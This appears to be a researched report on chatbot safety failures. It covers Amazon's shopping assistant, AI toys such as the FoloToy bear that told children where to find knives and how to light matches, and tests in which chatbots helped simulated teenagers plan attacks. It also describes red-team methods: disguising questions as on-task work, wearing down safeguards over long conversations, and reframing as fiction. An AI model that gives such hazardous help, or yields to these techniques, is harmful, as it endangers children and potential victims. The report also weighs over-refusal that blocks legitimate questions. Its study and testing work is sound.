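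An output filter may have interrupted the answer. Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus* mentions a streaming architecture, which displays an answer while the model is still producing it, so a filter may stop an answer only after the customer has read the beginning. A technical fault could also have caused the interruption.

In April the trade publication CIO.com reproduced two of the Amazon examples for *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). The bot wrote a short program that produces a well-known series of numbers and gave a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. The article also covers a similar example from the restaurant chain Chipotle, which says the example is fake.

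These answers use Amazon's computing time, but a pasta recipe doesn't hurt anyone. Nik Kale, a security specialist interviewed by CIO.com, estimates that a question about an order takes 200 to 300 tokens, the word fragments that companies often pay for, while a programming task takes more than 2,000. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner is less concerned, because most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models.

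Some people nevertheless treat off-topic answers as a warning of worse to come. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group told CIO.com that an attacker who gets code out of a shop's bot might wonder what else it will do. Lei and colleagues go further, claiming that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may be vulnerable to more serious failures. The concern has some merit, since the same system prompt may contain both the topic limits and some of the safety rules. But a model's refusal to help with a weapon comes largely from its safety training, which doesn't depend on whether it will write Python. Lei and colleagues used harmless exam questions, so their results can't show whether one failure predicts the other.

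It is also often unclear what counts as off topic. A reader of Tom's Hardware objected that it is perfectly reasonable to ask a shop to compare two kinds of processor if it sells both. The bolognese recipe could likewise lead to an order for tomatoes, and Amazon itself advertised the question about Rome's weather.

The two kinds of failure are easier to separate in a shop with a narrower range. Suppose a company sells only cleaning products and its assistant receives these questions:

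| | Harmless | Dangerous if the assistant simply goes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | "Which cloth won't scratch a glass hob?" | "Which two toilet cleaners should I combine for a stronger effect?" |
| Off topic | "How do I make spaghetti bolognese?" | "Can I take this cold remedy with my blood pressure tablets?" |

A topic filter separates questions by subject (the rows of this table), but a safety check has to separate them by danger (the columns). The topic filter blocks the question about bolognese and allows the one about mixing toilet cleaners, which some product labels warn against. It also blocks the question about medicines, so it does reduce danger in subjects the company has no reason to cover.

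A topic filter can also block a message that urgently needs an answer. A parent who writes "my child has swallowed some dishwasher detergent" is asking a medical question, and a strict filter might reply that the assistant only discusses cleaning products. The company should direct such a person to a poison centre or the emergency services before the filter applies.

### Building and measuring a topic filter

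Before launch, a company has no customers to supply examples of off-topic questions. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a method that works without such examples. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used it internally since September 2024. Developers write down what counts as off topic and which cases are likely to be difficult, such as very short messages. They then use a large language model to generate system prompts for many different assistants, along with relevant and irrelevant user messages for each. Finally, they train a much smaller model as a classifier on these pairs of prompts and messages.

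Chua and colleagues generated more than two million pairs with GPT-4o and used about 17,000 for most of their work. The classifier receives the system prompt and the user's message and estimates the probability that the message is off topic for that prompt. It can serve a new assistant without retraining because the assistant's subject is part of its input. The company chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks any message whose probability reaches it. A lower threshold catches more off-topic messages but also blocks more legitimate ones. The agency's system owners typically chose values between 0.4 and 0.6.

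Two measures describe the result:

Recall = off-topic messages blocked ÷ all off-topic messages

Precision = off-topic messages blocked ÷ all messages blocked

Recall falls when a filter misses off-topic messages, and precision falls when it flags on-topic ones. One of the trained classifiers had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.99 on new synthetic messages, and took about 0.03 seconds per message. A simpler method, which measured how similar the message was to the system prompt, had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.42. GPT-4o, with instructions to refuse off-topic questions and no separate filter, had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.94.

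Precision depends on how common off-topic messages are, and the synthetic data contained about as many of them as relevant ones. With equal numbers, the share of relevant messages that the classifier blocked by mistake is:

0.95 × (1 − 0.99) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.0096, or about 1 per cent

A shop would see a very different mix of on-topic and off-topic messages. If 5 per cent of 10,000 messages were off topic, the classifier would catch 475 of those 500, but it would also block about 91 of the 9,500 legitimate ones. Precision would fall from 99 to about 84 per cent, so roughly one blocked message in six would be legitimate. The filter's error rates would be the same as before, but a company that had read only the published precision might get more complaints than it expected.

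Chua and colleagues also report that their filter blocked between 86 and 99 per cent of the messages in each of three collections of harmful prompts. They paired each harmful message with a randomly chosen system prompt. A request for help with a crime is nearly always off topic for an assistant that answers questions about health policy, for example, so the filter could block it without recognising any danger. The test did not pair dangerous questions with the assistants most likely to receive them. It did not, for instance, give a cleaning shop's assistant a question about combining cleaning products. The high figures therefore apply to harmful messages from outside a product's subject and are little guide to how well the filter blocks those within it.

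The researchers also acknowledge that nothing counts as "off topic" if a system prompt allows the assistant to chat about anything. Amazon comes close to this because it sells books, medicines, tools and groceries, so almost any subject can lead to a purchase.

### Questions in disguise

In newer tests, Lei and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each off-topic exam question to resemble the assistant's own work while still asking for the same answer. Because the content was harmless, the tests measure the effect of this task framing separately from any effect of danger. On average, the 20 open-weight models failed to turn away 70.72 per cent of the disguised questions, nearly six times the rate for the plain ones.

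Closed models, which companies rent through the internet, varied widely. These figures are percentages for questions in English, with one open-weight model for comparison:

| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
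| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |

Lei and colleagues combine the columns into a single score. If A is the share of relevant questions accepted and R the average of the two refusal rates, then:

Score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

An assistant that refuses everything has an A of zero and so scores zero, as it should. For GPT-5, R is (98.38 + 63.35) ÷ 2, or about 80.9, and the score is 89.04. That score looks respectable even though the model accepted more than a third of the disguised questions, so a company choosing a model should look at the separate columns.

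All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. The best results show that models can learn to resist this kind of disguise. However, the researchers also deceived an assistant built on Claude Opus 4, a close relative of Opus 4.1, with a further rewriting that they did not publish. The smaller models matter because being cheap and fast makes them attractive for a shop's chatbot.

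One failure can also lead to others within a conversation. Lei and colleagues tested this with a human resources assistant that ran on Llama 3.3 70B. It normally refused 68.92 per cent of disguised questions, but after it had answered one, it refused only 2.79 per cent of those that followed. A company could reduce this effect by starting a new conversation after a suspicious exchange, but the assistant would lose what the customer had already explained.

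The researchers then added a reminder after each user message for the model to return to its system prompt. Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4.21 to 85.43 per cent, and it still accepted 98.29 per cent of relevant questions. The same reminder raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate from 37.32 to 93.81 per cent, but its acceptance of relevant questions fell from 96.67 to 56.57 per cent. A shop using the reminder with that model would turn away more than four in ten legitimate questions, so a company has to test the reminder on the specific model it uses.

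A company also has to test its chatbot's rules in combination. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) argues that tests of company chatbots usually cover one rule at a time and so overestimate how well a bot complies. The request for a T-shirt and acid is a simple example, because one rule requires the assistant to find clothing and another may require it to be careful with chemicals.

### Dangerous questions that belong in a shop

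Even a perfect topic filter would let through every request in the safety part of the *ShoppingComp* test (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), because they are all about shopping. The researchers, who work for the Chinese technology company ByteDance, had experts write 48 requests, each with a hidden hazard such as unsafe appliance installation or skin irritation from cosmetics. An assistant passed if it noticed the hazard and warned the customer or proposed something safer.

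Human experts passed 77.08 per cent of the questions. With web search, GPT-5 passed 36.67 per cent, GPT-5.2 35.42 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 28.33 per cent. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which reads many more pages, passed 37.86 per cent. The extra reading evidently did little to help the assistants identify hazards that the customer hadn't mentioned.

The models would probably do better in an ordinary shop than these results suggest, because the researchers removed questions that most of the assistants had answered correctly. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the answers. With only 48 questions, each one is worth about two percentage points. Even so, the gap between the best assistants and the experts is about 19 questions, too large to be explained by a few doubtful judgments. Tou and colleagues did not test Rufus or the models of 2026.

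These customers ask their questions openly and, like the parent with the cherry tomatoes, need a warning more than a refusal. The assistant has to check whether a product suits the intended use, as a good salesperson would ask what size of room a heater is for.

### What Amazon has disclosed about the successor

On 13 May 2026 Amazon merged Rufus in the United States with Alexa+, its general assistant, and named the combined product Alexa for Shopping. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that it is available in the app, on the website and on Echo devices. Customers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but the new assistant answers by default in the search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). It therefore also reaches people who never chose to talk to a chatbot.

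Amazon's help page *About Alexa for Shopping* describes a limit on the subjects the assistant handles. Customers may have to use another version of Alexa to set a timer or turn on the lights. The page also warns that the assistant "may not always get things right" and refers to an acceptable use policy, but it does not describe any filter for dangerous requests. In September 2026 Amazon announced that customers could ask the assistant whether a message really came from the company, which protects them against fraud but not against dangerous advice.

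Amazon probably has more safeguards than it describes to customers. ZenML's *Building Secure Generative AI Applications at Scale* (2025), a software vendor's summary of an account by Amazon, mentions several layers of filters and automated security tests for products such as Rufus. The Register's *How Amazon red-teamed Alexa+ to keep your kids from ordering 50 pizzas* (2025) covers the company's testing of Alexa+. Neither shows how often the current assistant gives dangerous help or wrongly refuses a customer. Independent researchers do not appear to have published a safety test of it, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether it still has the faults that Lasso and Futurism found.

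One of those faults, checking only the newest message, matters more in the new design. Amazon gives the example of a customer who discusses a science fair with Alexa at home, settles on a model volcano, and the next day asks the shopping app for supplies for "my science fair project that we talked about". The assistant can easily fulfil the request because it remembers the earlier conversation. A filter that checks only the new message would miss the volcano, and it would also miss a harmful purpose stated the day before. The safety check therefore needs access to the same memory as the product search.

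The assistant can also fill a shopping cart, and it can buy an item when the price falls to a level the customer has set. Sood (2026) reports in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* that it could handle more than 100 kinds of shopping task by late October 2026. A check on the written answer alone would miss those actions, just as Rufus's refusal left the heist products on the screen.

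## The AI teddy bear that explained matches to children

Amazon's assistant has to serve anyone who shops, but a toy maker can assume that its users are mostly children. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of toys with built-in chatbots. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, performed worst. It told researchers where to look for knives and pills, explained how to light a match and, in longer conversations, discussed sexual practices explicitly.

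An AI toy has the same parts as other product chatbots, plus a microphone and a speaker. Software turns the child's speech into text, a general-purpose language model writes a reply, and the toy reads it aloud. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, also sent recordings over the internet, but it could answer only with one of several thousand lines that writers had prepared.

### How PIRG tested the toys

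*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes four toys that PIRG bought as early examples of a new market. Besides Kumma, they were Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to Elon Musk's chatbot; Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; and Robot MINI, which couldn't hold an internet connection long enough for a full test. Curio recommends its rocket for ages 3 to 12, and Miko recommends its robot for ages 5 to 10. FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma.

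The researchers asked the toys how to find and use guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They had set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. Grok usually said it wasn't sure or told the user to ask an adult, although it did suggest where to look for plastic bags. Miko 3 gave likely places for plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave locations for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. For knives, it named two likely places and then advised the child to ask an adult for help.

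Kumma gave those locations while running OpenAI's GPT-4o, its default model. FoloToy also let owners choose other models on a web page, and the bear was running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, when it explained step by step how to light a match. Press reports often didn't mention Mistral. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, for example, lists the fire-lighting instructions among the bear's faults but names only OpenAI as the supplier of its model.

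Speech recognition caused a different kind of error. Miko 3 sometimes transcribed "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. A researcher who asked the robot to dance got a reply about a dance move in the game. The reply wasn't violent, but it shows that a toy's input filter checks the software's transcript, which may differ from what the child said.

The test shows that these toys could give such answers, but it doesn't show why one did worse than another. The toys differed in their models, instructions, filters and age settings, and Curio and Miko did not clearly say which models they used. At least three of the four seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's technology, so the differences between them may well come from what each toy maker added. To test that, researchers would have to run the same model with each maker's additions and repeat the same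 questions many times.

The comparison between Kumma's two models has the same weakness. Murray and colleagues note that the toys didn't always give the same answer to the same question, and call their results a sample. On another attempt, GPT-4o might have explained how to light a match, and Mistral Large might have declined.

### An answer that suits an adult

Most adults would find nothing wrong with an answer that says where people usually keep matches, but the same answer can endanger a five-year-old. Because the harm depends on the audience as well as the text, a filter designed for adults can work as its developers intended and still let a toy give a child dangerous information.

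In a later PIRG test, researchers asked another toy, the GoLabs AI Panda, about knives. It replied that people commonly store them in specific areas "depending on their type and intended use", according to CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids*. That answer would be acceptable for somebody organising a kitchen.

The right answer for a child often differs in content and not just in tone:

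| Question | A useful answer for an adult | A safer answer for a five-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| "Where would I find matches?" | The likely places | No location, and a suggestion to ask a grown-up |
| "What are these white tablets?" | How to identify them from the packet | "Don't put them in your mouth. Show them to a grown-up now." |
| "My brother swallowed a battery" | Get emergency medical help | "Tell a grown-up right now" |

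The last two questions show why a toy shouldn't change the subject whenever a child mentions something dangerous. Grok, which Murray and colleagues count among the toys with better safeguards, often did this. Changing the subject is a reasonable response to a question about knives but a poor one to a child reporting an accident.

A company can't solve the problem just by making a general safety classifier stricter. Suppose the classifier scores a pirate story with a sword fight at 0.3 for danger and a sentence about where to find kitchen knives at 0.05. Any threshold low enough to block the sentence about knives will also block the pirate story. The classifier ranks the two in the wrong order for a small child, and no threshold can correct that. It needs training examples labelled with children in mind, or the child's age as part of its input.

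Telling the model the child's age also helps, as *MinorBench* found when the system prompt said the child was 12. But Miko 3 said where to find matches when the age was set to five, so an age setting isn't enough without instructions about specific household dangers.

Kumma's explanation of matches included several warnings, including that matches were for grown-ups and that the child should never play with them alone. These warnings might help an adult who is teaching a child about fire, but a small child alone in a room may follow the instructions and ignore the warnings. An output filter that treats safety advice as a sign of a responsible answer would wrongly count these warnings in the answer's favor.

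Some of the other answers were less serious than the headlines suggested. Many children already know which drawer holds the knives, and a toy's answer about a particular house is only a guess. Instructions for using a match are worse because they may teach a child something new. PIRG also asked questions that a young child might never ask, although a child could easily ask where something is.

### What changes in a long conversation

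PIRG's researchers also raised sex, drugs and violence, early in a conversation and during sessions of ten minutes to an hour. All three working toys tended to avoid these topics at first, though Kumma often gave some information before changing the subject. In long sessions, Kumma became explicit and introduced ideas the researchers hadn't mentioned. Grok still refused to talk about weapons, even in a game about Norse warriors.

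Miko 3 had a simpler protection, because it normally stored nothing from one message to the next. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't answer. This probably makes the toy less fun, but it prevents a conversation from drifting towards an unsuitable subject.

OpenAI acknowledged the general problem in an August 2025 statement quoted by Murray and colleagues. It said safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so only the training's effect on the replies weakens.

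One possible reason is that the model receives the earlier conversation along with its system prompt, so after half an hour, one sentence saying that the listener is a child may have less influence among thousands of words about something else. Some products also drop or summarise old messages to save space, which can remove a fact such as the child's age if the company stored it in those messages. PIRG's observations fit both explanations but can't confirm either.

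A long conversation would also produce more failures if the safeguards didn't weaken at all, because it gives them more chances to fail. If each reply has the same probability p of being unsafe, and the replies are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in n replies is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, P is about 5 per cent after five replies and 45 per cent after 60. An observer might conclude that the toy had got worse, even though the risk per reply had not changed. A few good answers are also weak evidence that a toy will stay safe over months of use by a child.

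The researchers' questions may also be a cause, since in some of the long sessions they persistently asked about mature subjects. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the same question at the start of a conversation, after 30 minutes of harmless chat, and after 30 minutes spent gradually approaching the subject. They would have to repeat each version many times.

Lei and colleagues' experiment with a human resources assistant comes closer to such a test. After the assistant answered one disguised question, it refused hardly any of the questions that followed, which suggests that the content of a conversation can matter more than its length. But the questions were harmless, so the experiment can't show how quickly a toy's protection against dangerous answers would weaken.

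PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, at first responded as if to a child but later lost that context, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, said it took extended questioning to get past them. A child might never ask such questions, so these times don't mean that every long session becomes dangerous, nor are they a safe limit for play.

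The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and turning it off and on didn't erase the conversation. Cross pointed out that an adult or older sibling could leave behind a conversation that affects what the toy later tells a younger child. Parents would reasonably expect a restart to prevent this. A toy with this kind of memory needs separate profiles for different users, or at least a button that clears the history.

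A toy maker can also repeat the child's age with every message but, like the reminder Lei and colleagues tested, this might make some models reject legitimate questions. An output filter that receives only the latest answer and the child's age would avoid the drift altogether, but the toy would still need a check that covers the whole conversation.

### Off sale and back within about two weeks

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. A week later, OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy as a developer. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN on 19 November that the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI products from its website and started an internal safety audit. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) reports that FoloToy announced on 28 November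 that the bear was back on sale.

FoloToy says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that it repaired the toy by strengthening its rules on suitable content, tightening the limits on topics, and applying both through its own servers, where owners can't change them. These changes sound sensible, especially for a toy whose owners could switch models. The company didn't publish the rules or any error rates, so it's impossible to tell which change made a difference.

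FoloToy also says that PIRG retested Kumma and found it "better behaved". ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026) reports that PIRG again found improvements in Kumma in November 2026, and found that parents could turn off the chatbot on Miko 3. This is good evidence that a toy maker can fix at least some faults quickly, but it doesn't prove that about nine days was enough for a thorough audit, or that the bear no longer gives any dangerous answers.

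Other toys still gave dangerous information. ConsumerAffairs reports that the panda listed ten places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The Ebloma ILY Yeti mostly avoided mature subjects but still suggested where to find dangerous objects. Its makers may have thought more carefully about obviously adult material than about household hazards.

Accounts of the 2026 results differ on how common the problem was. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, a Vietnamese news report, cites PIRG's Maryland branch as saying that all seven toys told testers where to find hazardous items and two explained matches. National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety* mentions only two toys that gave instructions for finding such items. The counts may cover answers of different severity, since a suggestion to look in the kitchen is much less detailed than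 a list of ten places.

The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested a partly different group of toys: Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) judged 27 per cent of the toys' answers inappropriate for children and rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable". That figure depends on which questions the testers asked and what they considered inappropriate, so it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The result still makes it less likely that the problem PIRG found was limited to one badly made bear.

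### What the supplier and the toy maker each control

OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets other companies use its models to build toys for them. When PIRG asked about this, OpenAI referred to its usage policies, which require those companies to "keep minors safe" and prevent exposure to unsuitable content. It also said it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors activity on its services. Murray and colleagues found it unclear whether toy makers had to use the tools.

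This division makes some practical sense. The toy maker knows that the product is a teddy bear for children, whereas the model supplier receives text from an account and may not know who is speaking. The toy maker also writes the system prompt, decides how long the toy remembers a conversation, and can test the finished product. It should therefore be mainly responsible for making the toy's answers suitable for a child.

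The supplier has responsibilities too, because it trains the model, decides who gets access and can end that access. Landymore quotes OpenAI's response to a later PIRG report, in which the company says it also runs classifiers to help ensure that developers don't use its services to harm minors. These classifiers might catch sexual content involving a child, which is harmful in any product. They are less likely to catch an answer about matches, since the same answer is acceptable in a household advice app. A supplier that knows an account serves young children could apply different settings to it.

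In 2026 PIRG tested what AI suppliers ask developers at sign-up. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG's testers only for basic details, such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic also asked what they intended to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time.

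A question on a form is easy to answer falsely, so it would stop few dishonest developers. It would still help honest ones, because the supplier could respond with child safety settings and a list of required tests. It would also give the supplier a record of which accounts to check. Cross argues that it makes no sense for companies that have no child-safe chatbot themselves to let anyone with a credit card build a chatbot for children. Her criticism seems fair, because a basic check would cost the supplier little.

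Suspending a developer is a blunter measure, and Kumma shows its limits. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, but it had no control over Mistral Large, which had produced the match instructions. FoloToy later advertised access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore considers several explanations, including that FoloToy's claim was false, that it had opened a new account under another name, or that it was using one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models. PIRG couldn't establish which was correct, and a parent would be even less likely to find out.

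FoloToy says its toys don't depend on any single supplier by default and that its own rules govern safety whichever model it uses. This is a good principle because a toy maker may change models long after a family has bought the toy. But a rule that works with one model can fail with the next, so the company has to repeat its safety tests after every change. In November 2025, FoloToy's wrapper let through unsuitable answers from two different models.

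Letting owners choose the model creates a similar duty. If FoloToy offers five models, it has to test the bear with each one or remove the models it hasn't tested. The same applies to an age setting or a memory feature that parents can turn on.

Retailers decide whether the product reaches customers. KERO reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for toys that PIRG had flagged in 2026. Amazon also introduced a rule that AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements", according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*. A retailer can't realistically examine every possible conversation, but it can require the maker to identify the model, provide test results and report major changes.

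### Bans on toys and liability for software

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a four-year ban on making and selling toys with companion chatbots, according to The Straits Times' *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers toys for children under 16. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) explains that a covered toy remains illegal even if its maker adds content filters, parental controls or session limits.

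The law's definition of a companion chatbot includes human-like answers that adapt to the user and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions. A toy that answers questions about dinosaurs and keeps no record of them might therefore be legal, though a court could disagree. The ban is simple to enforce against a toy like the panda and doesn't depend on finding every way the toy's safeguards can fail. But it makes no exception for a company that has greatly improved its product, and it may keep useful educational toys off the market.

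Late in 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on selling and distributing AI chatbot toys, effective 90 days after her signature. A federal bill would ban chatbots in toys nationwide but hasn't become law. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand had already asked the Federal Trade Commission in March to investigate whether toy companies were marketing such products deceptively, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Duckworth's office.

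In *When an AI teddy bear crosses the line*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects regulators to compare marketing claims such as "age-appropriate" with a product's actual behaviour. Murray and colleagues note that FoloToy, unlike some competitors, had not claimed on its website to have strong safeguards. A rule against false claims could therefore be harder to apply to Kumma than to a toy that failed less badly but was marketed with stronger safety claims.

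The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. When judging whether a product is defective, a court considers the needs of the people it is meant for, so an answer that is safe for adults wouldn't necessarily excuse a toy maker. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable, and that could include the model supplier.

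Proving the connection may still be difficult. If a child gets hurt after following a toy's advice, the family may ask the toy the same question and get a safe answer. The best evidence would be a record of the original conversation and of the model and settings in use that day. Such records include what children say to their toys, so a company has to decide how long it needs to keep them and who can see them.

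## ChatGPT and other general assistants asked for dangerous instructions

A company that sells a recipe bot or a talking toy can use the product's purpose to decide what to block, but general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no narrow purpose. People ask them about chemistry homework, prescription medicines and the plots of crime novels, so an allowlist or a topic filter would block much of their intended use. The companies that run these assistants can still rely on the model's safety training, add safety classifiers, and monitor and close accounts.

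The same company often trains the model and runs the assistant, so it doesn't have to share responsibility with another company, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. But it knows little about the user. Someone who asks how a poison affects the body could be a nurse, a novelist, a worried parent or a person planning a murder. The company has to infer from the conversation who is asking, or have the model give an answer acceptable for all of them.

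### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the cases to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

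Most of this comes from people the Journal did not name. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, describes them as policy advisers, researchers who study biological weapons, and current and former employees of AI companies. Unnamed sources also said that experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate". Neither Pearl nor The Decoder mentions a document that outsiders could check.

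OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, so it does not seem to dispute that people asked them. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and tells the police when it considers a danger credible.

The figure of "hundreds" includes only people whom OpenAI detected or otherwise learned about, so there may have been others. It is unclear how many of the hundreds got a usable answer, or how many similar requests ChatGPT refused, so we can't calculate a failure rate. Pearl thinks they were real users and not testers, although the Journal only implies this. Neither account mentions anyone who went on to make a poison or a weapon.

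The Journal's sources also described disagreement inside the company. In summer 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The Decoder reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because this would hinder health researchers. The available accounts don't establish whether the lower rating reflected better evidence about the model or commercial pressure.

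Closing a user's account may not keep them off the chatbot. OpenAI closed an account in June 2025 over signs of violent activity, and eight months later its owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that she had opened a second account. OpenAI said the first account had not shown "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police. The family of a wounded child is suing the company and claims that ChatGPT gave the attacker guidance. A court has yet to rule on the claim.

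A lower threshold for reporting users to the police would probably identify more real threats, but also flag more novelists and angry teenagers. A company that reports users only when an attack looks imminent relies heavily on its model to refuse dangerous requests before then.

### Ten chatbots and users who hinted at violence

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, published *Killer Apps*, a report on a test it ran with CNN. The researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and talked to ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

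The 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland, included school attacks, political assassinations and bombings. According to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*, the supposed teenagers first showed clear signs of mental distress, then asked about past acts of violence and about targets and weapons. Their messages also contained clues to a motive, such as racist remarks or the language of "incels", an online subculture hostile to women. In one conversation, the user called women manipulative, asked how to punish them, and then requested a map of a particular school and the location of a nearby gun shop.

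Many of these questions would be harmless if someone else asked them. A parent might ask for the school map, and a hunter might ask about the gun shop, so a chatbot could recognise the danger only by connecting the question with what the user had already written. Amazon's Rufus failed in a similar way when it recommended rope to a customer who had expressed suicidal intent.

The researchers recorded chatbots giving advice on "locations to target" and "weapons to use", according to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Security Management reports that Perplexity assisted in 100 per cent of its responses and Meta AI in 97 per cent. ChatGPT assisted in 61 per cent, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than not, in 68 per cent and 54 per cent of cases respectively, according to HuffPost Greece's *8 στα 10 Chatbots Τεχνητής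 Νοημοσύνης έχουν την τάση να βοηθούν*.

The researchers also recorded whether a chatbot tried to talk the user out of violence. Claude did so in 76 per cent of its responses, which is more often than it refused. At least 8 per cent of its responses must therefore have discouraged violence without being refusals. The average for all ten products was 12 per cent. If each product gave the same number of responses, the other nine averaged only:

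(10 × 12 − 76) ÷ 9 ≈ 4.9 per cent

Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, was the only product that actively encouraged violence, which it did in seven cases.

OpenAI called the researchers' methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to better detect and refuse violent requests. Google objected that the researchers had used an older model that no longer ran Gemini, and that some of the model's answers had been appropriate. Meta said it had fixed the problem, and Microsoft told CNN that new safety features had improved Copilot, as MobileSyrup reports.

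Google's objection limits what the test can show about the current Gemini, but it doesn't make the results wrong for the product teenagers were using in December 2025. Gizmodo fairly described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. Answers within one conversation depend on each other, so 18 scenarios provide less evidence than the number of responses suggests. The score also counts only help given to a supposed attacker, so a chatbot that refused every question about schools or guns would get a perfect score but be useless to parents and hunters.

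The large differences between products are harder to dismiss. Claude's performance shows that a company could do much better than most of these did. But Claude still failed to refuse in about a third of cases, so Imran Ahmed, who runs the nonprofit, goes too far when he argues that its performance proves the risk is "entirely preventable".

Testers have had similar results with more recent models. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that investigators for the US Congress obtained detailed attack plans from popular chatbots in under half a day in May 2026. In December a group of American prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against the planning of gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

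### Judging the user or limiting the answer

The users in *Killer Apps* revealed their motives. A more careful person would leave the motive out and ask a question that sounds like engineering or coursework. Users have also obtained material by asking for a story or a historical account after a direct question failed.

OpenAI proposed a different approach to such requests in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had previously trained its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse. This made the decision depend heavily on wording. In one example, two requests asked for the same hazardous technical information, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the one that sounded like a calculation but refused the one that sounded slightly more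 suspicious.

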